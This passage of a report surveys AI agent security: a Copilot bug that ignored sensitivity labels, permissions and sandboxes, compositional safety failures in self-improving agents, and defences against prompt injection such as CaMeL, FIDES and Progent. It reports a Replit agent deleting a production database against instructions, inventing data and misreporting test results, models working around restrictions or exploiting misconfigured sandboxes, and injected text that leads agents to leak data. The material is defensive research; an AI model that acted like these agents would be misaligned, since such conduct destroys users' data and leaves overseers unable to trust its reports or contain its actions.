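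For a time, the policy failed in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft described it in a service notice (CW1226324) on 3 February. In the notice, Microsoft attributes the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in those folders despite their labels. Other folders don't appear to have been affected. Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by 24 February.

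According to TechInformed, public copies of the notice don't disclose when the fault began, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The users had written the emails themselves. This limits the harm, but the policy was meant to restrict Copilot, not the email's author. A company might trust an employee with a confidential message and still not want an AI system to process it.

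Microsoft also told the BBC, in a statement that DIGIT reproduces, that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". This is compatible with the failure because the label was on the email, the policy was in force, and the user had the right to open the message. But the code that selected emails for Copilot didn't apply the policy to every folder, so the system lacked what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation.

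Replit's agent acted against an instruction in its conversation, which a model may do in one session and not in the next. Copilot's fault was in ordinary software, so a simple test had a good chance of finding it. Office 365 for IT Pros points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, which makes that folder an obvious one to test. Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance specialist, told The Stack that a customer's security is "only as strong as the provider's latest code push". Customers could rely less on the supplier by placing a harmless labelled message in each folder and asking Copilot about it after every update.

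A stricter design would give Copilot its own account, with no right to open labelled mail. The mail system would then refuse the request even if the selection code skipped the policy. Copilot instead uses the user's access rights, so it can reach everything the user can, and the policy has to work every time to keep it out of labelled mail.

### Separate databases and narrower credentials

An instruction is poor protection against rare but serious mistakes, because an agent has many chances to make one. Suppose that it has *N* opportunities to break a rule and breaks it with probability *p* each time, independently of the others. The probability of at least one violation is

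1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

An agent that obeys an instruction not to delete live data 99.9% of the time has about a 63% chance of breaking it at least once over 1,000 independent opportunities. If its credentials don't include the right to delete live data, its attempts fail however often it disobeys, as long as it has no other route to the data. Agents sometimes look for other routes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, two of which involved Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping.

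Replit now gives the agent different permissions for each database. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can create and alter tables in the development database but can read production data only through a read-only copy. A mistaken command like the one in July 2025 would therefore destroy test data but leave customer records intact.

The agent can still affect live data when a user publishes a new version of an app, because Replit then applies any changes to the development database's structure to the production database. If the agent deleted a column during development, publishing can delete the same column from production, along with the customer data in it. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on an updated copy of the live database, and waits for approval. This protects the data only if the user understands the warning,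 and Replit markets its service to people who can't program.

With read-only access to production data, the agent can't delete a customer's address, but it could still repeat the address in a reply or copy it into a test file. To prevent this, a company would have to remove read access too, and the agent could then no longer use live records to find out why an app is failing.

Replit also took time to separate the development and production databases for every app. It shut down shared databases from its older system on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the incident, and its documentation still explains how to check whether a published app uses the same database for both.

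Backups can limit the damage if these restrictions fail. Replit offers checkpoints for the development database and lets users restore the production database to an earlier point in time (*Data recovery*). Its Core plan keeps seven days of history, so users on that plan cannot restore data deleted more than seven days ago.

### Sandboxes for coding agents

Many coding agents run commands on the user's own computer, often with the same access to files as the user. A sandbox, which the operating system enforces, reduces that access.

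Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the sandbox in Claude Code. By default, a command in the sandbox can change files only in the project's folder, though it can read almost everything on the computer. It can connect only to approved internet addresses, and all its traffic goes through a program outside the sandbox. The same restrictions apply to any program the command starts.

Anthropic explains that a sandbox needs to restrict both file and network access. If it restricted only files, an agent under an attacker's control could read the user's secret login keys and send them to the attacker. If it restricted only the network, the agent could tamper with system files to gain network access. By default, Claude Code lets commands read most private files, and only the network restriction keeps them from sending those files elsewhere.

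A sandbox of this kind might not have saved Lemkin's database. An app that uses a remote database needs to connect to it, so the user would have to approve the database's address. The sandbox would then allow the connection without checking whether a command reads or deletes records. The database allows or rejects each command based on the agent's credentials.

Claude Code's sandbox also covers only commands that the agent sends to the operating system. The agent's built-in tools for editing files and controlling the screen follow separate permissions. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it, although a company can configure it to stop instead. Anthropic warns that even a working sandbox doesn't protect the project's own files, because an agent that can write to the project folder can also damage the code there.

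Incorrect sandbox settings are another weakness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes a search of the company's records of recent internal tests for sandbox failures. The company found no case in which a model broke through the boundary of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had made use of incorrect settings in some sandboxes, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

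### The cost of narrower permissions

Tighter permissions also hinder useful work. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a discussion on Replit's forum, one user called the separation of the two databases "honestly a little annoying" for an app under active development. Others suggested ways to return to a single database, which would bring back the original risk.

In another discussion, *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user who had worked with databases since 1989 couldn't see how to change a field's type in the live database. The change had to convert existing data and take effect together with new code. Replit's current publishing process meets part of this need, but it does so by letting changes made in development reach the live data.

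Docker, a widely used program for running software in isolated environments, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, the agent may ask the user to approve running it outside. A company can turn off this option, but then some tasks will fail unless it has listed the necessary exceptions in advance. If it leaves the option on, users get more of the approval requests that the sandbox was meant to reduce.

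Someone also has to decide how broad each permission should be. A programmer may approve a large code-sharing site so the agent can download software, but the agent could then upload private files there. Claude Code's sandbox checks a connection's address but not its encrypted contents, so it can't distinguish the two uses. Enforcing rules about where data may flow requires a check that takes the data into account.

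SaaStr recommends giving agents access to production only with explicit, temporary authorisation and a record of what they do. The owner then wouldn't have to predict every task when setting up the system, but whenever the agent needed live data, it would have to wait for a person to authorise access and choose its scope. Permission to correct one customer's record is much safer than permission to edit the whole table, but it takes more work to set up and doesn't cover the next customer.

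Permissions can't enforce every rule, either. Lemkin also complained that the agent had invented data and lied about the results of a software test. An agent that builds an app needs to write to the development database, and the same permission lets it fill the database with fictional people. Permissions also can't stop an agent from making false reports, and Lemkin had to try the rollback himself to find out that it worked.

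## Updates to an agent that are safe alone and unsafe together

Some agents change their own scaffold as they work. They save lessons from past tasks in memory, rewrite their standing instructions or add tools, while the language model stays the same. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a risk of such updates with an agent that manages bank accounts. Its prompt names the members of a group authorised to use the accounts listed in its memory. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to the memory. Bob can use the new account only if both updates are made, because without the first he isn't authorised and without the second the account isn't there.

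The example assumes that Bob shouldn't have this access, although the rule as written allows it. One person might have approved the new group member and another the new account, without anyone considering whether Bob should use that account. Telephone engineers know a similar problem with call waiting, which announces a second call during a first, and call forwarding, which redirects calls when the line is busy. Each works well alone, but on a line with both, a second call triggers two conflicting responses.

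Some failures are easier to catch because a single update causes them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent saved strategies from ordinary programming tasks, and its refusal rate for harmful requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Testing the agent after the memory update would reveal that drop, but testing Bob's membership and the new account separately would reveal no problem.

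### Four configurations for each pair

To test whether such failures occur in practice, Zhang and colleagues combined four existing self-improvement methods in one agent based on Qwen3-32B. The methods save lessons in memory, rewrite the prompt, write reusable procedures called skills, and build tools. No attacker took part, and the team didn't design the updates to cause harm.

For each request, the team chose two updates to different components and ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. A pair was eligible only if the agent was safe in the first three configurations and could still do its task with either update alone. The team counted a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates and the record of the run showed that the violation depended on both.

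| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Eligible pairs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.01% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.18% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.53% |

The eligibility rule excludes a pair if the agent was already unsafe or if either update alone made it unsafe or unable to do the task. This removed 443 of the 600 pairs on AgentDojo and 171 of the 182 on Agent-SafetyBench. The failure rates therefore describe only updates that had passed separate tests, which are the ones a careful developer would accept.

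### How the choice of pairs affects the rates

The AgentDojo result comes from a narrow set of cases. The 600 pairs are ten combinations of updates, each tried on 60 requests. The requests are all variants of one banking task, calculating a refund, and the combinations draw on one memory update, nine prompt updates and one tool update. All ten combinations include the tool update, so one badly designed tool could account for all 22 failures.

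On Agent Security Bench, the team tested ten specialised agents, in fields such as finance, medicine and education, on 47 ordinary tasks. Each agent could gain a tool with serious consequences, such as one that shuts down systems or manages grades. The team left out tasks whose wording might authorise the tool's use. It also discarded a set of updates if any one of them led the agent to use the new tool on the task that had produced the set. This earlier selection helps explain why so many pairs were eligible, and it may also have lowered the failure rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rate to the broader range of tasks and the different way of choosing pairs.

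Agent-SafetyBench adds little evidence about frequency. With two failures in 11 pairs, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

Every pair on AgentDojo and Agent-SafetyBench combined a tool update with a memory or prompt update. An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, so a run without the tool is a weak test of the danger. Comparing the tool alone with the tool plus the other update is more informative. Bob's case combines a prompt update with a memory update, and these two benchmarks' pairwise counts include no pairs of that kind.

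A language model's behaviour also varies between runs. Suppose a tool update alone leads to a violation in 1.5% of runs, and the update paired with it has no effect. With one run per configuration, about 1.5% of eligible pairs would look like joint failures, close to the rate on Agent Security Bench. The team's inspection of tool calls and their effects reduces this risk, but repeating every configuration many times would be a stronger check.

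Zhang and colleagues set out to show that updates that are acceptable separately can become unsafe together, and the 43 failures are reasonable evidence that this happens with Qwen3-32B. They don't offer the rates as estimates for deployed agents. Another model might behave differently after the same updates, since models vary widely in how readily they use tools for harmful requests.

### Three updates at once

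Testing every pair of updates isn't enough either. Zhang and colleagues also tested sets of three updates in all eight combinations. A set was eligible only if the agent passed with no updates, with each update alone and with each pair. With all three updates, the agent failed on 15 of the 138 eligible sets in AgentDojo (10.87%) and 3 of the 578 in Agent Security Bench (0.52%). Agent-SafetyBench had only nine eligible sets, which the team considered too few to analyse.

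The number of combinations grows quickly as an agent accumulates updates. If it has *m* memory entries, *p* prompts and skills, and *t* tools, the number of combinations with at most one item from each component and at least two items in total is

*mp* + *mt* + *pt* + *mpt*

Ten items in each component give 1,300 combinations, and 100 in each give 1,030,000. One more memory entry adds *p* + *t* + *pt* combinations, which is 120 in the smaller agent and 10,200 in the larger one. A developer would have to test each new combination on several tasks, and repeat this after the next update.

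The formula still leaves out many cases, because an agent often reads several memory entries at once. If any selection of items can matter, 30 items allow more than a billion combinations.

Tests can also miss an interaction even when they include all the updates involved. A memory entry about refunds has no effect until the agent retrieves it, and the test tasks may never cause the agent to do so. The agent could then pass every test and fail months later, when a customer's request leads it to retrieve the entry and use a new tool in the same task.

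### Harmless items that add up

Items within the same component can also interact. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that writes new skills after each round of command-line tasks. Its success rate rose to 62% with 105 skills, then fell to 50% with 179. Some skills were harmful on their own, while others were harmful only when the agent read them together, because their advice conflicted.

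The team's remedy is to test skills individually and then as a group before the agent can use them. A skill joins the group only if it improves the group's measured performance on separate tasks. With this procedure, the agent succeeded on 72% of the 50 tasks using 37 skills, compared with 64% using 58 skills without the group test. The difference is about four tasks, so its size is uncertain. These figures measure success at ordinary tasks, not safety, although a developer could use the same procedure with a safety test.

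Removing bad skills later worked less well. Deleting eight harmful skills recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points that the agent had lost since its peak. The agent had written later skills with the harmful ones in its prompt, so the new skills could contain the same mistakes. Deleting those later skills too recovered 6.7 points, but this required a record of which skills were in the prompt when the agent wrote each new one. Existing skill libraries don't keep such a record.

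*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a safety problem that also grows with the number of items. The researchers let agents save experience from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful ones. All seven models tested became less safe. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% to 51%. When they replaced the saved experience with equally long general instructions, the rate was 38%, so the longer prompt can't explain the increase.

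Retrieving more entries at a time made the agent even less safe. The entries mostly describe how to get things done, which seems to strengthen the agent's tendency to act when it should refuse. The risk here builds up across many entries, and deleting any one of them might make little difference, whereas in Bob's case a reviewer could point to the two updates responsible.

### A proof with three capabilities

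The formal version of Bob's case concerns rules that need several inputs. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Cosimo Spera of the company Minerva CQ represents a system as a set of capabilities and rules for gaining more. The rule

{*a*, *b*} → *c*

means that a system with both *a* and *b* can also obtain *c*. If either is missing, the rule does nothing.

The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), contains every capability the system can reach from *A*. The calculation starts with *A* and repeatedly adds the results of every rule whose inputs are all present, until nothing new appears. The set *A* is safe if cl(*A*) contains no forbidden capability.

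The theorem is that two safe sets can form an unsafe set when joined. Take three capabilities, *u*, *v* and *f*, of which *f* is forbidden, and a single rule, {*u*, *v*} → *f*. Then

cl({*u*}) = {*u*}

cl({*v*}) = {*v*}

cl({*u*, *v*}) = {*u*, *v*, *f*}

The first two sets are safe because each lacks one of the rule's inputs. Their union has both inputs, so it reaches *f*, which completes the proof. In the banking example, *u* is Bob's membership, *v* is the new account and *f* is Bob's access to it.

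The failure can occur only if some rule has more than one input. If every rule had a single input, a forbidden capability would follow from a single starting capability through a chain of rules. That capability would belong to one of the two original sets, so that set would already have been unsafe.

Similarly, a rule with three inputs produces a failure that appears only when all three updates are combined, because any two leave one input missing. The same holds for any number of inputs, so a developer who has tested all combinations of up to 10 updates still has no general guarantee about combinations of 11.

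Spera concedes that the counterexample is "intentionally minimal" and that security researchers have for decades studied how capabilities can be combined to gain extra privileges. Spera's *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) restates the theorem in Datalog, a rule-based language for querying databases, in which the whole counterexample is the rule "*p* and *q* imply *r*". Spera claims that both the application of the idea to AI agents and the methods built on it are new. The methods are the subject of a provisional patent.

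The theorem shows that separate checks can't guarantee a safe combination in general, but not how often real combinations fail. Spera examined 900 records of tasks involving several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step with more than one necessary input. Many such steps are harmless, such as reserving a flight, which requires both a price and a visa check. The percentage also depends partly on the automatic method used to identify the inputs.

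Spera proposes listing the minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe sets of capabilities that become safe if any one capability is removed. Every unsafe combination contains at least one of these sets, so a complete list would make new combinations easy to check. But the list can be very long. If a forbidden result needs 20 ingredients and the system has two alternative sources for each, there are more than a million minimal unsafe sets.

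Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set belongs on the list is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast method for large systems. This appears to be a mistake, because one closure calculation shows whether the set is unsafe, and one more for each capability shows whether removing that capability makes the set safe.

A more practical obstacle is that any calculation requires knowing the rules first. A database's permissions follow written rules, but nobody can list every combination of memories and instructions that would lead a language model to misuse a tool.

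### Monitoring the combinations in use

Zhang and colleagues' monitor is meant to predict which combinations matter. It records items in the scaffold, each one a version of a memory entry, prompt, skill or tool. It also records groups of items that might interact, such as Bob's membership and the new account. Each group spans at least two components. A group can have three or more members, because pairs couldn't represent a failure that involves three items together.

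After an update, the software finds existing items closely connected to the change and proposes combinations of them with the new item. A smaller language model, Qwen3-8B, discards combinations that seem implausible. While the agent works, the monitor tracks which items the current decision involves. Once every item in a combination is active, the monitor checks the resulting action before it takes effect and blocks it if it is unsafe. If the new account arrived months after Bob joined the group, the monitor would make this check only once a run used both.

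The team compared the monitor with a check on every action and with two methods that test updates before accepting them. In *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a language model traces each safety failure to the responsible part of the scaffold and edits that part. The system then retests the whole scaffold before keeping the edit. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further*, save computation by testing each change mainly on tasks related to the behaviour it should improve, along with some that might reveal side effects. They designed their method to raise task success, not specifically to prevent safety failures.

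The table shows how many of the pairwise failures remained:

| Safeguard | AgentDojo | Agent-SafetyBench | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| Testing by Xu and colleagues | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Testing by Qu and colleagues | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Check on every action | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor stopped 40 of the 43 failures, while the two testing methods stopped 31 and 29. The testing methods can detect only interactions that occur during their tests, but the monitor watches the run in which the harm would happen. With the monitor, failures remained in at most 1.27% of eligible pairs on any benchmark, but this rate is a less direct measure of its effect because most of those pairs were safe without it.

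The monitor checked 33.6% of the agent's proposed actions on AgentDojo, 20.1% on Agent-SafetyBench and 24.6% on Agent Security Bench. It added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. It needed 82 to 185 extra test runs for each update, while the method of Qu and colleagues needed 260 to 1,200.

### Combinations the monitor doesn't predict

The monitor is certain to detect a combination only if it is already in the monitor's record. If the software never proposed the right group, or Qwen3-8B discarded it, a harmful action can go ahead unchecked. On AgentDojo, extending the search for related items from two steps to three reduced the remaining failures from four to two. A fourth step left the number of failures at two but raised the share of actions checked from 33.6% to 47.6%.

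After noticing a combination, the monitor also has to decide whether the action is unsafe. In these experiments, it used each benchmark's own safety criterion, which also determined what counted as a failure. An operator would not be given such a criterion. In the banking example, somebody would first have to decide that Bob may not use the account. The results are therefore better evidence that the monitor checks at the right moments than that it would judge unfamiliar actions correctly. Even checking every action missed one failure.

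The monitor isn't designed for conflicts between two skills or for the gradual effect of many memory entries, because each group has to span two components. With the monitor, the agent completed its task in 54.5% to 63.3% of eligible pairs, slightly more often than with a check on every action. The published comparison gives no success rate without a safeguard, so it isn't clear how many tasks either safeguard disrupted.

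For an agent that makes payments, checking every action may be reasonable even if it adds a minute or two per task, because the check doesn't depend on predicting which combination is dangerous. Fixed rules on where data may flow have the same advantage.

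## Checking each action at the point where it takes effect

Several recent agent designs put a reference monitor around the model, on the assumption that someone will eventually mislead it. Every tool call that could do harm has to pass through ordinary program code, which applies the same rule regardless of what led the model to propose the call.

The designs mainly address prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents are unlikely to reliably resist such instructions while they depend on current language models. They argue that developers must ensure that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger actions that harm the system or its surroundings.

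### How CaMeL divides the work

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses two language models and an interpreter, a program that carries out code line by line. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts work together:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program specifies which tools to call, in what order, and what to do with the results.
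2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables, and the planner never sees their contents.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their records.
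5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short function that examines the arguments and their records and then allows or denies the call.

The planner writes the program before any tool runs, so hostile text can't add a step to it, but the text can still affect which of the program's branches the interpreter follows. CaMeL also trusts the user, so separating the models doesn't protect against a user who asks for something harmful.

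### An address taken from a document

Suppose that a user writes, "Tell Bob we're meeting at 3pm. His email address is in the project notes." The planner might produce this program, which resembles an example by Nikolaou and colleagues:

```
notes = read_file("project notes")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
send_email(address, "We're meeting at 3pm")
```

An attacker who can edit the notes might add an instruction to send the user's files elsewhere. Only the quarantined model would read it, and that model can't send anything. But the attacker could also replace Bob's address with another one. The program would then run as planned and send the message to the wrong person. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, because the attacker has changed only a value that the plan uses.

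The interpreter's records provide the missing protection:

| Value | Source | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| "We're meeting at 3pm" | The user's request | Yes |
| notes | A file that others can edit | No |
| address | The quarantined model's reading of the notes | No |

If the policy for sending email requires a recipient from a trusted source, the interpreter denies the call even when the address really is Bob's, because the policy checks only where the address came from. The user would then have to type the address or approve the message, unless the planner can look Bob up in the user's own contacts and the policy treats them as trusted.

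A practical policy has to allow some untrusted text in the body of the message. If the user had asked for a summary of the notes, the summary would be untrusted too, and a rule against untrusted text would forbid the task. An attacker could therefore still falsify a summary that goes to the right person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in a similar example, where an agent sends the day's schedule to the user's boss.

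### Completed tasks and computing costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack applications, along with attacks planted in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. In later tests, CaMeL was still secure, but task performance fell further. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack.

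Other tests give higher completion rates. Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks in its original evaluation. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49 tasks, or 51%. They compared it with their own extension, which checks the plan before running it. On 22 tasks, both systems allowed plans that failed to do what the user wanted, and on 17, both blocked the plan. Only the extension completed the other nine, mostly because CaMeL had blocked a call based on information available only at run time. A better planner could complete many of the 22 tasks, but completing the blocked ones also depends on the policies.

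CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B, at least ten times as long as the undefended agents took. Both papers propose competing defences, and the researchers may not have tuned CaMeL as carefully as their own systems.

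In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents carry out together. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The team configured no policies, so this loss comes from having to plan without seeing any results, and blocked calls would lower completion further.

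The benefit is also harder to measure with strong models. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. A fixed set of attacks can't measure how much protection the interpreter adds to such a model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that in a large test, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model.

### Labels and readers in FIDES

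CaMeL has to plan the whole task in advance. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, lets the model choose one step at a time. Each piece of data has a label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, x and y, the result is trusted only if both are, and

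readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document, and Bob, Carl and Dina may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both.

The software around the model checks every tool call against rules about these labels. One basic rule allows a consequential call only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who are permitted to read it. The developer can apply either rule or both to each tool.

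In an ordinary agent, a single untrusted email would make the whole conversation untrusted, and the agent could no longer take consequential actions. FIDES hides such text in a variable, which the model can pass to another tool without reading it. If the model reads the variable, the agent can no longer take those actions. The model can instead query an isolated model about the text, which can answer only yes or no. A single yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. The team left these queries out of its main tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

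With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without its rules. With the rules, none succeeded, once the team had discounted a few that AgentDojo had misjudged or that did no harm. The rules also stopped every attack when the team added them to the ordinary agent. Hiding the text mainly lets the agent complete more tasks under the same rules:

| Application | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
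|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The average completion rate across the four applications fell from 84% without rules to 50% with FIDES. Many of the banking failures were intentional, since the task was to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. The travel result has a different cause. The rules allow most travel tools after the agent has read untrusted text, so FIDES gained little from hiding that text, and GPT-4o often used the variables badly. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

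### Permissions for one task in Progent

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take there. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by placing a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker uses a set of rules for each task and blocks any call that no rule allows. Each rule names a tool and limits its arguments, for instance by allowing Slack messages only to Alice.

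A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold, checks whether the new rules would allow any additional calls. If they would, the change needs approval.

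In the team's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list emailed by Alice. The first policy only lets the agent search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting messages, which someone has to approve. The next change restricts Slack messages to the user's own account and takes effect immediately. If a hostile email then causes the model to propose forwarding the inbox to a stranger, the solver identifies this as a new permission and the approver can refuse it.

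On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. But in this test the approver accepted every new permission, as a careless user might, so the result measures how well GPT-4o writes rules more than how well the solver protects the system. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it, no attacks succeeded.

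Progent doesn't record where a value came from. It could restrict the meeting message to one address, but if it had approved the attacker's address, it would have no record that the address came from the notes. It also can't prevent attacks that use only permitted calls. But it doesn't change how the agent normally works. In *SecureClaw*'s comparison, an adapted version of Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded.

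### Simpler agents and the Rule of Two

A developer who needs an agent for only one kind of work can often avoid this machinery. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, each of which gives up some flexibility. The most restrictive, the action selector, turns a customer's request into one of a few fixed actions, such as fetching a link to the last order, and never reads the result. In plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted.

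Other patterns let a model read untrusted text but restrict what it can pass on. To collect invoices, an agent can give each file to a separate model that may answer only whether the file is an invoice. A hostile file could still be wrongly included among the invoices, as a forged invoice could be anyway, but it can't make the agent send other files. The dual-model pattern separates planning from reading, as CaMeL does. CaMeL is also the paper's example of an agent that writes a program and then executes it. The last pattern removes the user's prompt before the agent writes its reply, so a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote can't also use the prompt to get a discount.

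Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a still simpler test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities:

- Processing untrusted inputs
- Accessing sensitive systems or private data
- Changing something or communicating with the outside

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. An email assistant could satisfy the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, having no access to private mail, or sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft.

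The Rule of Two limits the damage from prompt injection, but other risks need other safeguards. Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks that the rule does not cover. Replit's agent, for example, could have satisfied the rule and still deleted the database, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that it had read hostile text.

| Design | What it enforces | Enforced by | What is given up |
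|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A plan made in advance, with rules on the origin and readers of each value | The interpreter | Tasks whose steps the planner can't foresee, and computing time |
| FIDES | Rules on untrusted influence and permitted readers | A check in the agent's main loop | Tasks that require acting on untrusted text |
| Progent | A list of allowed tools and arguments | A checker between the agent and its tools | Unattended work when a task needs new permissions |
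| Design patterns | Limits on what untrusted text can influence | The software around the model | The ability to carry out arbitrary tasks |
| Rule of Two | At most two of the three abilities | The developer's settings or a person | One ability, or unattended work |

### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent gave instructions to a database agent and a notification agent. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. A hostile instruction in the database reached the coordinator as untrusted data, so it couldn't change the coordinator's plan. But the coordinator put the summary into its written request to the notification agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, and its planner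 added an email sending the applicants' details to an outsider.

Each agent's interpreter had tracked the data correctly, but the record of the data's origin disappeared when the text passed from one agent to another. In the team's version of AgentDojo, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every remaining successful attack crossed between agents in this way.

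The repair gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keep their records when they move to another agent. No attacks succeeded with this change, but it lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points.

### Agents that click on a screen

A policy for sending email can check the recipient because the tool has a separate field for it. An agent that operates a computer through the screen may provide only a "click" call with a pair of coordinates. The same call could close a window or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

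*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to computer use without data policies. The planner has to anticipate what the screen might show, so its programs contain about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The system retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

Hostile content still couldn't add new steps, but it could influence the choice between existing ones. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included closing such notices. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking another model to confirm what the screen showed. These checks can fail, as image classifiers do, so they don't extend CaMeL's guarantee to what a click actually does.

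### Writing and maintaining the rules

Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. They recommend writing shared rules in a dedicated policy language so that staff can review and reuse them. In Progent, a language model does much of the policy writing, and a company can add fixed rules that no task may override. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that manually written rules are still error-prone and that hostile tool results could lead the model to relax its policy. The solver addresses the second objection as long as the approver rejects the relaxed policy.

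The two basic rules in FIDES need less maintenance, but somebody has to label the data. For their test, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company doesn't have a list of future attacks. If it wrongly labels a shared file as trusted, the checker will apply its rule correctly and still allow a call it should block.

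Some rules also concern the whole task. A security team might require its agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer and to eventually resolve every incident it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues check such requirements by turning CaMeL's program into a diagram of all its possible steps and examining every route before any tool runs. Their checker caught all seven unsafe plans in one test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen most of the test's rules because CaMeL's policies can't easily express them. The advance check could reproduce only 22 of 28 CaMeL policies. The other six depend on facts such as who can open a file when the call is made, so they still have to be checked then.

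### Requests for approval

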